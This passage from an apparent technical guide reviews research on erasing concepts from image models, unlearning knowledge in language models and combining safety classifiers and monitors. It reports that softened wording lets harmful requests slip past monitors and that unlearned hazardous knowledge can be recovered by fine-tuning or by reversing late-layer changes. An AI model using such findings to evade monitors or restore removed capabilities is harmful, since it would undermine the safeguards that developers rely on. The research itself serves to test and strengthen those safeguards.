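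| SPM | 10.0% | 65.0% | 78.5% | 63.5% | 26.00 |
| SuPLoRA | 7.5% | 4.2% | 83.4% | 65.0% | 26.09 |

Grouping the concepts mainly saved space. Giving each concept its own parameters again raised storage for those parameters from 7.1 to 28.5 megabytes but hardly changed the other results. Freezing B mattered more. The parents scored 26.21 with the specially chosen B frozen, 26.08 with a random B frozen, and about 25.2 when training could change B. Most of the benefit to the parents may therefore come from giving the edit fewer ways to change the model, and only a little from the choice of directions.

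In an appendix, the researchers tested more detailed parent concepts for the celebrities. They grouped the celebrities by gender, then added occupation and finally skin colour, so that one group might contain white male actors. The parents' CLIP score rose from 26.09 to 26.51. This is weak evidence about hierarchies with several levels, because the parents' definitions changed between versions. The appendix also doesn't report how well the celebrities were erased in each version, or whether the model kept "actor" and "person" as separate levels.

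A developer should check the parents a language model proposes. In this study, the model placed "space shuttle" under "airplane", which fails the all-and-some test. Eight of the 30 objects were each the only object under their parent, such as "dalmatian" under "dog", so grouping them had no benefit. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress concepts less effectively when the concepts have little in common.

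### Where the side effects occur

A developer can't retest everything after each edit, so it helps to know where damage is likely. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, studied this with 25 concepts in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. They erased one concept at a time and generated 500 pictures of each of the 25. An image classifier then checked whether the requested concept was among its five best guesses. They defined the effect of erasing concept e on concept j as

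Δ(e, j) = G₀(j) − Gₑ(j)

where G₀(j) is the share of pictures of j that the classifier recognised before the edit, and Gₑ(j) is the share afterwards.

Removing "English springer", a breed of spaniel, reduced recognisable springers to zero. It also damaged pictures of the other four dog breeds but left most of the other groups unchanged. Other edits followed the same pattern, which Bui and colleagues call locality. The exceptions were pictures of oboes and bell cotes (small structures that hold church bells), which almost every edit damaged, even the removal of Taylor Swift or Van Gogh. The original model already drew oboes and bell cotes unreliably. A developer should therefore also test some weakly learned concepts, even if they are unrelated to the list.

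The effects were also asymmetric, so Δ(i, j) could differ from Δ(j, i). For example, removing one breed of dog might damage a second breed more than removing the second would damage the first. Thesaurus links between related terms apply in both directions, so a developer who uses them to choose test cases needs to measure the effect in each direction. Bui and colleagues found the same general pattern in a later version of Stable Diffusion, although the sensitive concepts there were bell cotes and projectors.

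### Choosing a replacement concept

The damage also depends on what the developer replaces a springer with. Bui and colleagues tried a synonym, two siblings (other concepts under the same parent), the parent, two unrelated concepts and an empty prompt.

Redirecting the target to a synonym caused the least damage to other concepts but was the worst at removing the target. Unrelated concepts and the empty prompt did more damage to the target's neighbours. Redirecting "English springer" to its parent, "dog", also harmed other breeds, and in some groups the parent was slightly worse at removing the target. Siblings, such as a Clumber spaniel for a springer, preserved other concepts best while still removing the target.

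Bui and colleagues then developed a method that searches for a suitable replacement during editing. In tests that removed five object classes and kept five others, 95.6% of the pictures of the kept classes remained recognisable, compared with 97.6% before editing and 79.9% for the best rival method. The results depended on the candidates for replacement. When these came from a ChatGPT-generated list of things resembling each target, the search replaced "church" with concepts such as "chapel" and "shrine", and the classifier still found the erased classes among its five best guesses in 58% of the pictures.

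Removing all 25 concepts at once was harder. With a hand-picked list of possible replacements, 31% of the pictures for erased concepts still showed them, and 92% of the pictures of other objects remained recognisable. With a list of 3,000 common English words, these figures fell to 20% and 74%.

*SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared types of replacement for ten targets, including corgis, knives and the Eiffel Tower. The table shows how much each type reduced a score for the presence of the target and the same score for its neighbours.

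| Replacement | Examples for "corgi" | Reduction for target | Reduction for neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| near-synonym | Welsh corgi | 4.2% | 1.4% |
| similar-looking concept | dachshund, shiba inu | 10.1% | 2.0% |
| parent or empty prompt | dog | 12.9% | 2.6% |
| sibling | poodle, beagle | 15.5% | 2.3% |
| unrelated concept | banana, airplane | 25.3% | 4.5% |

Siblings removed more of the target than the parent or an empty prompt did, and caused slightly less damage. Unrelated concepts removed the most but did about twice as much damage to neighbours.

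SELECT uses a target concept's siblings both to replace it and to specify what the model should keep. A language model first lists concepts that share the target's parent but differ in their defining attributes. A program then discards those that share too many of the target's associations, because a replacement for "blood" that also suggests wounds and stains, for example, could bring the blood back. The replacement is the remaining sibling that fits most naturally into prompts about the target, and the program adds others to the retain set. For "corgi", it chose "dachshund" as the replacement and retained poodles, beagles, basset hounds, chihuahuas and pugs.

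Across nine objects, the target remained recognisable in 0.5% of pictures with SELECT, compared with 36% when the replacement was always "ground". For synonyms of the target, the figures were 8% and 44%. Both versions preserved about 92% of the neighbours. However, SELECT's retain set contained neighbours while the comparison version's contained unrelated objects, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the replacement from that of the retain set. The definition of a sibling is also loose. Zhang and colleagues classed "dachshund" as merely similar-looking in the experiment with ten targets, but SELECT later chose it as a sibling.

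Removing broad concepts depended more on a good replacement than removing narrow ones did. With "ground" as the replacement, the model still drew recognisable dogs in 74.5% of pictures once "dog" was removed, but recognisable corgis in only 8% once "corgi" was removed. SELECT reduced these figures to 3% and 0%. To investigate the difference, the researchers copied one layer at a time from an edited model into the original and measured how much of the erasure carried over. The effect was spread over more layers for "dog" than for "corgi". Across 100 objects, concepts with more widely spread effects tended to be harder to erase, though the correlation was moderate, at about 0.4.

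In a long list, a target's best replacement may be a sibling that is also a target. When Zhang and colleagues erased 100 celebrities, some of the siblings that SELECT proposed were also due for removal. They therefore used SELECT only to choose replacements, and used a fixed set of 100 other celebrities as the ones to keep. With MACE, this reduced recognition of the erased celebrities from 2.5% to 1.6%, but recognition of the celebrities the model was meant to keep also fell, from 79.0% to 76.9%.

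### Limiting the edit layer by layer

*HOSE*, short for "Hierarchical Orthogonal Subspace Erasure", also has a hierarchy, but it consists of layers in the network instead of broader and narrower concepts. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HOSE*, confine each edit to directions that the concepts to keep hardly use. They put the representations of those concepts in the columns of a matrix C and calculate

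M = CCᵀ

The eigenvectors of M are directions at right angles to one another, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly the kept concepts use that direction. The editor may change the weights only along directions whose eigenvalues fall below a threshold. The threshold is strict in the early layers, which handle edges and textures that many concepts share, and looser in the deeper layers, which handle more specific content.

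The researchers removed nudity and violence together, using a threshold that varied by layer. A detector found 116 exposed body parts in the edited model's pictures, down from 560. Using the loose threshold in every layer lowered the count to 54 but made the pictures worse, while using the strict one gave better pictures but a count of 178. Varying the threshold was therefore a compromise between removing the target and preserving picture quality.

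A separate check for harmful content flagged 2.1% of the pictures, down from 3.9%, and four of the five rival methods did better. Wei and colleagues suggest that violence is harder to isolate because it has no fixed appearance and overlaps with many other concepts.

The tests on objects include an apparent exception to locality. Removing "tench", a fish, reduced detection of churches and cassette players by 11 percentage points each. But nearly all the reported changes are multiples of 1/36, which suggests that there were 36 pictures of each class. Each drop would then be only four pictures, too few to conclude much from about unrelated concepts.

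### Listing parents, children or both

To remove a whole class by editing weights, a developer should list both the parent concept and its children. "Vehicle" is a useful entry because it states the policy and covers types of vehicle that nobody has listed, but it makes a poor forget set on its own. The forget set also needs examples of cars, buses and trains, with varied descriptions of each. The tests should include some vehicles that the forget set doesn't name, since no list will name them all. This advice is partly an inference, because Saha and colleagues compared ways of removing an object's variants but not ways of removing the different kinds within a class.

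If only some of the children are restricted, the parent and the unrestricted children belong in the retain set. Someone removing 30 celebrities should therefore check the edited model's pictures of "a person" and of other celebrities. An unrestricted sibling can also serve as the replacement for a restricted concept. When a developer removes an entire class, the replacement has to come from outside that class, which may cause more damage.

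These results come mainly from pictures of everyday objects in Stable Diffusion. Newer image models often use larger language models to interpret prompts, and these may connect "car" with "vehicle" more closely. Malware development has no characteristic appearance, and its narrower concepts are harder to list than types of vehicle. A safety classifier that uses written definitions works differently from an edited image model, so its rule about vehicles may cover cars without a separate entry.

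## Can knowledge be removed from a language model along a chosen boundary?

An image model edited to remove "vehicle" may still draw cars. Removing a fact from a language model is similarly difficult, because users can ask for it in countless ways and the model should keep many closely related facts.

Peleg and colleagues call this an asymmetric generalization problem. The retain set can only sample the knowledge that should stay, and unlearning can damage whatever the sample leaves out. The retain set therefore determines the boundary as much as the forget set does.

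### A test built around one disaster

Peleg and colleagues' dataset, SUITE (Selective Unlearning of Isolated Topics and Events), defines each topic by 25 facts. For the *Challenger* disaster, one fact is that the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. The table gives example questions that test what a model has lost and what it has kept.

| Question | Type | Edited model should |
|---|---|---|
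| How many seconds after liftoff did *Challenger* break apart? | direct | not know |
| Which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff? | reverse | not know |
| How far into the flight did the January 1986 disaster happen? | indirect | not know |
| In what year did *Challenger* first fly? | closest related topic | answer |
| How many seconds did Usain Bolt take to run 100 metres? | same form | answer |
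| How deep is Challenger Deep? | same word | answer |
| In what year did Julius Caesar die? | general knowledge | answer |

The related topics form 16 tiers. The closest tier contains other facts about the shuttle itself. Tiers further out cover subjects such as the loss of the shuttle *Columbia*, and then other accidents and space missions. Five tiers and all the indirect questions appear only in the test.

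The test asks three questions about each fact, each worded 15 ways, and counts the fact as forgotten only if none of the 45 wordings reveals it. This measure is strict. If each wording had an independent 2% chance of revealing a fact, at least one would reveal it about 60% of the time (1 − 0.98⁴⁵ ≈ 0.6).

The older training set in the comparison copied the design of an earlier dataset. It had direct questions about the disaster and questions on related topics, but no reverse questions and no questions that shared only a word or a form with the target. The researchers trained a small Llama model on each set, using six unlearning methods, and tested every resulting model with SUITE.

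| Method | Facts remaining, older design | Facts remaining, SUITE | Retained accuracy, older design | Retained accuracy, SUITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no editing | 100% | 100% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| GradDiff | 16% | 4% | 23.8% | 45.2% |
| NPO | 96% | 12% | 40.8% | 39.8% |
| PDU | 92% | 36% | 39.5% | 46.8% |
| RMU | 100% | 100% | 46.9% | 49.8% |
| JensUn | 12% | 0% | 45.7% | 49.1% |
| JensUn++ | 4% | 0% | 47.1% | 50.5% |

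GradDiff trains the model away from the forget examples and towards the retain examples. NPO treats the target answers as undesirable and lowers their probability. PDU treats unlearning as constrained optimisation. RMU pushes the model's internal representations of forget texts in a random direction. JensUn teaches the model to decline, as does JensUn++, which Peleg and colleagues developed from it.

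Each fact is worth four percentage points, so the better training set reduced the number of facts remaining after NPO from 24 to three, though retained accuracy fell by one percentage point.

With better examples, the choice of method still matters. After training on SUITE, the RMU model revealed only two of the 25 facts in reply to direct questions, but 24 in reply to reverse ones. A test with only direct questions would have made the removal look nearly complete.

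The comparison somewhat favours SUITE, because its training and test questions follow the same plan, though no question appears in both. The comparison also changed several features of the training set at once, so we can't tell which addition helped most. The figures in the table come from one topic and one model with three billion parameters. SUITE has only three other topics: the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and the court-ordered guardianship of the singer Britney Spears. All four topics consist of facts with short answers, so the results may not carry over to a skill such as writing malware.

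Accuracy fell most on knowledge closest to the target. With the older training design, accuracy on other facts about the shuttle fell from 44% to between 0% and 16%, depending on the method. Even with JensUn++ trained on SUITE, the Llama model's average accuracy on the closest tier fell from 44.0% to 38.7% after the researchers had removed all four topics.

A developer also has to decide what the model should output in place of a missing fact. In the same four-topic test, 84% of the GradDiff model's answers about the removed topics were gibberish, and some methods led models to generate made-up, damaging claims about Britney Spears. JensUn++ produced no gibberish because it trains the model to give a proper refusal, such as a statement that it can't verify the information.

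### Facts, people and topics

A list entry may call for removing a single fact, everything about a person, a topic, or one use of a topic. Each of these leaves a different question about the boundary unanswered.

| Unit | Example | What the developer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| single fact | a person's former employer | which other facts would let someone infer it |
| entity with all its relations | everything about that person | what to do with facts that also concern someone else |
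| topic | the *Challenger* disaster | where related topics begin |
| harmful use of a topic | attacks on computers, but not their defence | which requests count as harmful |

*GONE* (2026) defines a single fact as a triplet, such as ("Einstein", "won", "Nobel Prize"). It draws its triplets from public databases and turns each one into a direct question, paraphrases and questions that need several steps of reasoning. This precision suits people who want a company to delete their contact details but keep the rest of their profile. *FAME* (2025) notes that such partial deletions are common in practice but that benchmarks rarely test them, because it is hard to write questions that isolate one fact about a person.

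Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, build a larger unit from triplets. Let (s, r, o) stand for a subject, a relation and an object. The concept of an entity e is the set

U(e) = {(s, r, o) : s = e or o = e}

An edited model should not supply any triplet in U(e) that the prompt doesn't already contain. If e is Harry Potter, the model should no longer say which school he attended or name him when someone asks who defeated Voldemort. The second requirement also removes a fact about Voldemort, who isn't on the list. Removing knowledge of a real person this way will also remove some facts about relatives and colleagues.

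The developer then needs a forget set that represents the whole entity. According to *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), earlier work found that many methods meant to remove whole entities still behave as if they were removing individual examples, and that their results depend heavily on the quality of the forget set. Yamashita and colleagues had the model write its own forget set of triplets and explanatory sentences about the target, then trained it not to produce them.

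They tested this on 30 real people, one at a time, counting only facts the model had known beforehand. With standard gradient ascent, which trains a model away from given texts, Mistral-7B forgot each target completely when the texts came from Wikipedia, but it then correctly answered only 12% of questions about other people's attributes. When the model had written the texts itself, it still forgot each target completely and correctly answered 84% of those questions.

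A fuller list of triplets preserved even more knowledge about other people. When the researchers prompted the model with specific relations, such as place of birth, the triplets covered 88% of the known facts about the target instead of 38%. Accuracy on other people's attributes then rose from 84% to 89%, and a similar change raised it from 70% to 86% on a Llama model. This method has no retain set, so the improvement came entirely from a better forget set. Well-chosen examples probably help because they remove the target with fewer changes to the weights.

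Yamashita and colleagues leave out procedural knowledge, such as how to make a bomb, because it doesn't break down easily into triplets. This excludes much of what a safety list restricts.

Developers also can't rely on a diagram of relations to predict side effects. *PrivUn* (2026) reports that deleting personal data damaged associated data, but the damage did not follow explicit relationships such as social networks. A developer who deletes one employee's details therefore can't use an organisation chart to predict which other employees' details will be damaged.

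### Removing a harmful use and keeping the rest

Safety lists often need to separate two uses of the same knowledge. In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris tested whether unlearning can separate such uses for 68 dual-use concepts. The most common were cybersecurity, social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access) and disinformation. Annotators merged rare, narrow concepts into broader ones, such as SQL injection into database exploitation.

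The forget and retain sets consist of 2,583 pairs. Each pair contains a harmful answer from an existing dataset and a benign answer about the same concept, which GPT-5 wrote with a similar length and structure. The researchers trained models on both kinds of answer, then applied four unlearning methods to remove the harmful answers.

Another language model scored the results from 0 to 1 for harmfulness in reply to harmful requests and for helpfulness in reply to benign ones. The separation score for a concept c is

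separation(c) = helpfulness(c) − harmfulness(c)

The overall score is the average over concepts, weighted by their number of requests. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| both halves, no unlearning | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| both, then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| both, then SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
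| both, then UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| both, then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| benign half, plus refusals of harmful requests | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| benign half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The model trained only on benign answers shows what a clean boundary would look like. The best unlearning method achieved half that model's separation between harmful and helpful answers. On a smaller Qwen model, the best method scored 0.26 and the benign-only model scored 0.56. Gradient ascent suppressed harmful answers about as well as benign-only training, but it also destroyed most of the helpful ones.

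Refusal training separated the two uses better than any unlearning method. It had an advantage, because its training data included a refusal for every harmful prompt. The test also didn't check whether the ability to give harmful answers remained in the weights.

How well a concept was separated depended more on the concept and the model than on the method. On the smaller Qwen model, anonymity and social media were among the three best-separated concepts for all four methods, and robotics and surveillance were among the three worst. On Llama, the best three were encryption, social engineering and telecommunications for every method. Automation ranked near the top for three methods on Qwen but near the bottom for all four on Llama.

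The method still affected the overall level, as the table shows. But a developer who finds that one entry works badly can't expect another method to fix it, and good results for an entry on one model are weak evidence that it will work on another. Each entry needs its own test on the model the developer plans to release.

These rankings have limits. The harmful and benign answers come from different language models, so an edited model might partly separate them by style. The test requests resemble the training data, and some concepts have few pairs. Kale and Harris also excluded concepts with no legitimate side, such as bioterrorism, so the results provide little evidence about the most severe entries on a list.

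### Damage just outside the boundary

Older benchmarks rarely detected damage close to the target because their questions about what the model should retain were mostly on other topics. Researchers often test for hazardous knowledge with WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. They usually pair it with MMLU, a general exam in many subjects, to check what a model has kept. If 2% of MMLU's questions were close to the removed topic and accuracy on those fell by 50 percentage points, the overall score would fall by only one point.

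Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, found losses of this kind with WMDP++, an extension of WMDP. They used GPT-5.2 to write 100 safe but advanced questions in each of biology and cybersecurity, with wording and technical depth similar to the hazardous questions. After RMU removed hazardous knowledge from the Zephyr model, its MMLU score fell by about one point, from 58.7% to 57.6%, but its score on the safe biology questions near the boundary fell from 98% to 47%. Another method, ELM, lowered a Llama model's score by six points on MMLU and by 59 points on the safe cybersecurity questions.

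A hundred questions are enough to show losses this large, but too few to rank methods that differ by a few points. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but only language models checked the biology ones.

Some requests don't fall clearly on either side of the boundary. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), who created the benchmark BLUR, ask what a model without bioweapons knowledge should say about Botox as a treatment for migraines. The treatment is ordinary medicine, but its active ingredient, botulinum toxin, can also be used as a weapon. A forget set of weapons texts and a retain set of general exam questions don't determine how the model should answer.

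BLUR tests a simpler kind of mixture by combining a question the model should no longer answer with an unrelated one it should still answer. The researchers measured how much of the unedited model's answer to the harmless question reappeared, in order, in the edited model's answer. For models edited to forget Harry Potter, this share was 26% to 31% when the harmless question stood alone and 10% to 15% when it followed a Harry Potter question. On a benchmark about famous people, the share fell to about a third of its value. Hu and colleagues give no matching figure for the unedited model, so part of the fall may come from having to answer two questions at once.

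Another test replaced one wrong answer in an MMLU question with a term from the hazardous texts. A question about abstract algebra might list "Mpro", a viral enzyme, among its options. The correct answer didn't change, but the accuracy of a model edited with RMU fell from 61% to 50%. Models edited with gradient ascent or NPO were hardly affected.

Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, asked edited models which pigment makes plants green. Models edited with RMU correctly answered "chlorophyll", but produced nonsense when a preface mentioning biosecurity came before the question. Putting a WMDP question before each MMLU question lowered the RMU model's MMLU accuracy from 56.4% to 29.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

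Ling and colleagues trace the problem to where RMU sends the model's internal representations. A random direction takes them away from the hazardous knowledge, but it may also take them somewhere that the later layers can't use. Their own method, RA² (Retain-Anchored Attraction), gives each representation v from a forget text a destination

ρ(v) = Σ αⱼ rⱼ

where the rⱼ are nearby representations from retain texts and the weights αⱼ add up to 1, with nearer ones counting for more. Training moves v towards ρ(v), while a second term keeps the later layers' response to retain texts as it was. When the researchers matched the methods for forgetting, RA² scored 56.6% on the ordinary exam and 43.0% after the hazardous questions. The principle resembles the choice of a replacement in image models, where a sibling concept does less damage than an unrelated one. RA² still lost more than 13 points,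 so it reduces the problem without solving it.

Instead of a single set of neighbours, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured damage at many distances from the target. They took 584 topics from WMDP's biology questions, found the Wikipedia articles most similar to each and generated about 353,000 questions from them. The ripple effect at distance x is

R(x) = average of [U(before, c) − U(after, c)]

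over all concepts c at that distance, where U is the model's accuracy on questions about c. All eight methods they tested did the most damage near the target and less further away. ELM's effect faded smoothly, while GradDiff's remained large even for distant subjects.

The curves for two methods, ELM and RMU, were nearly identical across the base models tested. This does not necessarily contradict the finding in *ConceptGuard* that the model matters more than the method, because the two studies measured different things. Rinberg and colleagues averaged over hundreds of topics, which hides whether a particular topic does well on one model and badly on another.

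They also found that accuracy fell much less on questions about a target's closest neighbours than on the WMDP questions, even when both covered the same topic. Diamant and colleagues, by contrast, found severe damage to neighbours. The wording may explain the difference, because the WMDP++ questions imitate the style of the hazardous ones, while RippleBench's questions come from encyclopedia articles. If so, how much an edit lowers accuracy on a question depends partly on the question's style, not only on its subject.

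A developer can't decide from distance alone whether a model should keep its knowledge of a neighbouring article. The article closest to "2001 anthrax attacks" in RippleBench is "Anthrax weaponization", and a model that still answers questions about it is under-restricted. For another topic, a close neighbour may be harmless virology that the model should keep. Someone has to label each neighbour using the entry's scope note and exclusions.

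### Boundaries between languages

Most unlearning research uses English, but a restriction on malware or a person's address should usually hold in every language. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing facts in one language also removes them in others. They taught models facts about invented authors in one language, removed the facts about a few of them in the same language or another, and then asked about those authors in each of five languages.

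A Qwen model that had learned the facts in English scored 93 out of 100 on English questions about the targeted authors. Unlearning in English lowered this score by 90 points. Unlearning the same facts in German lowered it by 17 points, in Turkish by 16, in Russian by 13 and in Chinese by 7. Forgetting generally spread most between languages that share a script and a family, but not always. Unlearning in English removed more from a model that had learned the facts in Turkish (55 of 99 points) than from one that had learned them in German (41 of 90).

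*Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) also found that forgetting was mostly specific to one language, with partial transfer between similar languages such as English and French. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports uneven transfer in three other models, and that transfer can be stronger in one direction than in the other.

Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, used 800 pairs of matched facts in ten languages. Each pair had a target fact to remove and a neighbouring fact to keep. For instance, a fact about Hurricane Helene might be paired with one about Hurricane Milton, another storm of the same season. The researchers taught a Llama model every fact in all ten languages, then applied six unlearning methods in one language at a time.

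When the aim was to remove a fact everywhere, answers in the other nine languages matched the correct ones slightly better than answers in the language used for unlearning did. Shao and colleagues conclude that forgetting was incomplete, but the averages are less worrying. All six methods averaged below 0.21 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer, which is the score of a model that had never learned the targets. Forgetting did clearly fail to carry over between some pairs of languages. With one method, unlearning in Bengali left a score of 0.52 in English, while unlearning in English left only 0.01 in Bengali.

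With NPO, the neighbours' score fell only slightly in the language of the edit, from 0.76 to 0.74, but dropped to 0.39 in the other languages. This is probably because the retain set contained only the language of the edit. Including a neighbour in the retain set in English may therefore not protect it in Thai.

Shao and colleagues also tried to make the model forget a fact in one language and keep it in the other nine, as a stress test of control. None of the methods could do this. The targets' score in the other languages fell from 0.81 before the edit to at most 0.18 after it.

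Peleg and colleagues had better results with SUITE. Adding unfamiliar test questions, including some in French and Spanish and some designed to get around the edit, raised the share of remaining facts by at most two percentage points. But both languages are fairly close to English. A developer whose users write in many languages should translate the retain set as well as the forget set, and test each pair of languages in both directions.

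### Whether the knowledge is gone

At least some of this forgetting suppresses knowledge instead of removing it. Xiang and colleagues found that unlearning left intact most of the representations that languages share and mainly changed later layers, which turn those representations into words. They recovered about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in a Gemma model by counteracting this change while the models ran, without retraining them.

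Further training can also bring knowledge back. Hu and colleagues recovered some of it by training on harmless texts that didn't contain the answers, and recovered more when the texts were closely related to the removed topic. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download and train. However, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted such training.

Scores on ordinary questions don't show which edits will resist attempts to recover the removed knowledge. Diamant and colleagues removed hazardous biology from a Llama model with RMU and, separately, with SimNPO. On ordinary questions, the two versions scored 25% and 26%, about what guessing would give. Under the most effective of several recovery attempts, the RMU version rose only to 28%, while the SimNPO version reached 60%, not far below the original model's 69%. But the RMU version also lost nearly all the safe biology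 knowledge near the boundary, scoring 26% on questions the original model had answered perfectly.

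## What happens when entries overlap or many are checked at once?

Filters and classifiers don't change the model's weights, so adding one to a list doesn't affect how the others work. It does affect the whole list's error rate, because a harmless request gets through only if no entry blocks it.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose each of k entries has its own classifier, which wrongly flags a harmless request with probability p. If the classifiers err independently, all of them leave the request alone with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability that at least one flags it is therefore

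P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each of 200 entries has a 0.05% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless request, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Someone who sends 20 unrelated harmless requests then has an 86% chance of at least one wrongful flag.

The total depends on how much the errors overlap. If all 200 entries erred on the same requests, the total would stay at 0.05%. If no two erred on the same request, it would be 200 × 0.05% = 10%, so independent errors are close to the worst case.

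Real lists fall between these limits. Entries for several dangerous viruses may all flag the same harmless question about vaccines, while entries for malware and hate speech have little reason to err together. To measure the overlap, a developer can run every entry on the same large sample of harmless requests and count how many requests at least one entry flags. The result converts into an equivalent number of independent entries:

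k* = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

If 200 entries with error rates of 0.05% together flag 3% of harmless requests, k* is about 61.

Karne (2026) measured this in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* with seven monitors, some of them classifiers. Each had a threshold that flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary chatbot requests. For any two monitors, between 1.5% and 1.9% of the requests were flagged by at least one. That share would have been 1% if both had flagged the same requests and 1.99% if they had flagged requests independently. Most pairs were closer to independence, even though all seven monitors look for harmful requests in general. Entries on unrelated subjects would probably overlap even less. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of requests from a second collection, so a total measured on one group of users may not hold for another.

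A developer can also count the harmless requests that only one particular entry flags. Removing that entry would reduce the total number of harmless requests flagged by exactly this count. If the counts vary widely between entries, as they may, rewriting one overly broad entry, as Anthropic did with biology, can prevent more false flags than deleting dozens of narrow ones.

### Why most flags can be wrong

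Harmful requests are rare, so even a small false alarm rate can produce far more wrong flags than right ones. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a list that catches 95% of them and flags 9.5% of harmless requests will produce 95 right flags and about 95,000 wrong ones.

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| harmful | 100 | 95 |
| harmless | 999,900 | about 94,990 |

Only about one flag in a thousand is right. With a false alarm rate of 0.05%, about 500 flags would be wrong and roughly one flag in six would be right. Whether a developer should accept so many wrong flags depends on how bad a miss is compared with a wrong flag, as in the threshold formula for a single entry.

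Accuracy on a test set can hide this problem. *Jev-Guard* (2026) reports that its system for checking the actions of AI agents was 85.2% accurate on a set of content-safety tests, but the system wrongly flagged 54.3% of the safe examples. Accuracy was still high because the system caught over 98% of the unsafe examples, which must have made up about three quarters of the set. If only one request in 10,000 were unsafe, the same error rates would mean an accuracy of about 46%.

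### Splitting entries and sharing out the errors

Suppose a developer splits one entry with a false alarm rate of 0.05% into ten narrower ones. If each new entry has its own classifier with a rate of 0.05%, the total false alarm rate can rise to about 0.5%. If the ten entries only add finer labels to what the old classifier flags, the total doesn't change.

A developer can instead fix the total and work backwards. To keep it at Q with k independent entries, each needs a rate of

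p = 1 − (1 − Q)^(1/k)

which is roughly Q/k. For 200 entries and a total of 0.05%, that is one error in 400,000 harmless requests. A sample of 10,000 would usually contain no such errors, so it couldn't show where to set each threshold. It is more practical to adjust the thresholds together until the whole list flags an acceptable share of the sample.

Monitors also miss more harmful requests when their thresholds are stricter. Karne tested this with 344 harmful requests that a model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. When each monitor was allowed to flag 1% of ordinary requests, the best pair missed 108 harmful requests but flagged 1.8% of ordinary ones. When Karne limited each pair to flagging 1% of ordinary requests in total, the best pair missed 163 harmful requests, more than the 153 that gpt-oss-safeguard missed alone. All seven monitors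 together missed 184 under the same limit.

Those monitors covered the same harms, so dropping the weaker ones left no harm uncovered. Entries on a restriction list usually cover different harms, and deleting "fraud" to make room for "malware" would leave fraud unrestricted. A developer can instead allow more false alarms for the entries where a miss would do the most harm.

### One classifier with many labels

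A single classifier can also check the whole list. *SingGuard* (2026) describes one with 8 broad dimensions, 27 categories and more than 80 finer risk types. A developer can use all of these, choose a subset or add new rules. *GSPR* (2025) describes a similar classifier, instructed to decide first whether a request is safe and then to name the one category that best fits an unsafe request. With this design, adding a label doesn't add a separate classifier with its own false alarms, although a longer policy may still cause the model to make more mistakes.

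Getting every label right is much harder than getting one right. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which models applied several policies at once and passed a case only if they judged it correctly under every one. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model passed 46.3% of cases, and OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner passed 52.2%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were ten and errors were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each would score about 46%.

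Checking rules separately doesn't always help. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge one rule at a time, its rate of exact matches rose by 16 percentage points for policies with exceptions, but fell by 6 for policies whose rules were already independent.

### A broad screen followed by a finer one

When two checks screen the same request, the result depends on how the developer combines them. Blocking a request if either check flags it catches more harmful requests but raises more false alarms, while requiring both flags catches fewer and raises fewer false alarms. The table assumes that each check catches 90% of harmful requests, wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones and errs independently of the other.

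| Block when | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| the first check flags | 90% | 1% |
| both flag | 81% | 0.01% |
| either flags | 99% | 1.99% |

*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) compares the two rules under the same 5% limit on the whole system's false alarm rate. It also warns against reporting one rule's detections with the other's resource use, as an earlier implementation did, because no real system would have both.

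Requiring agreement helps with base rates. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for penetration testing, expresses this in odds. Let Ω be the odds that a request is harmful before any check, and let Λ be a check's detection rate divided by its false alarm rate. If the checks err independently, the odds that a request flagged by both is harmful are

Ω × Λ₁ × Λ₂

In the example with a million requests, the first check gives odds of about 1 to 1,000. A second check that confirms 90% of the flags on harmful requests and 1% of the flags on harmless ones has Λ₂ = 90, which improves the odds to about 1 to 11. If the second check repeats the first one's mistakes, Λ₂ is 1 and the odds stay the same.

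Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different checks make the same mistakes, using 560 actions that an AI agent should not be allowed to take, such as deleting a company's database. A set of fixed text patterns missed 13.4% of the actions and a language model missed 10.5%. Only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. But when two language models each missed 10.5%, 5.2% got past both, almost five times the expected 1.1%.

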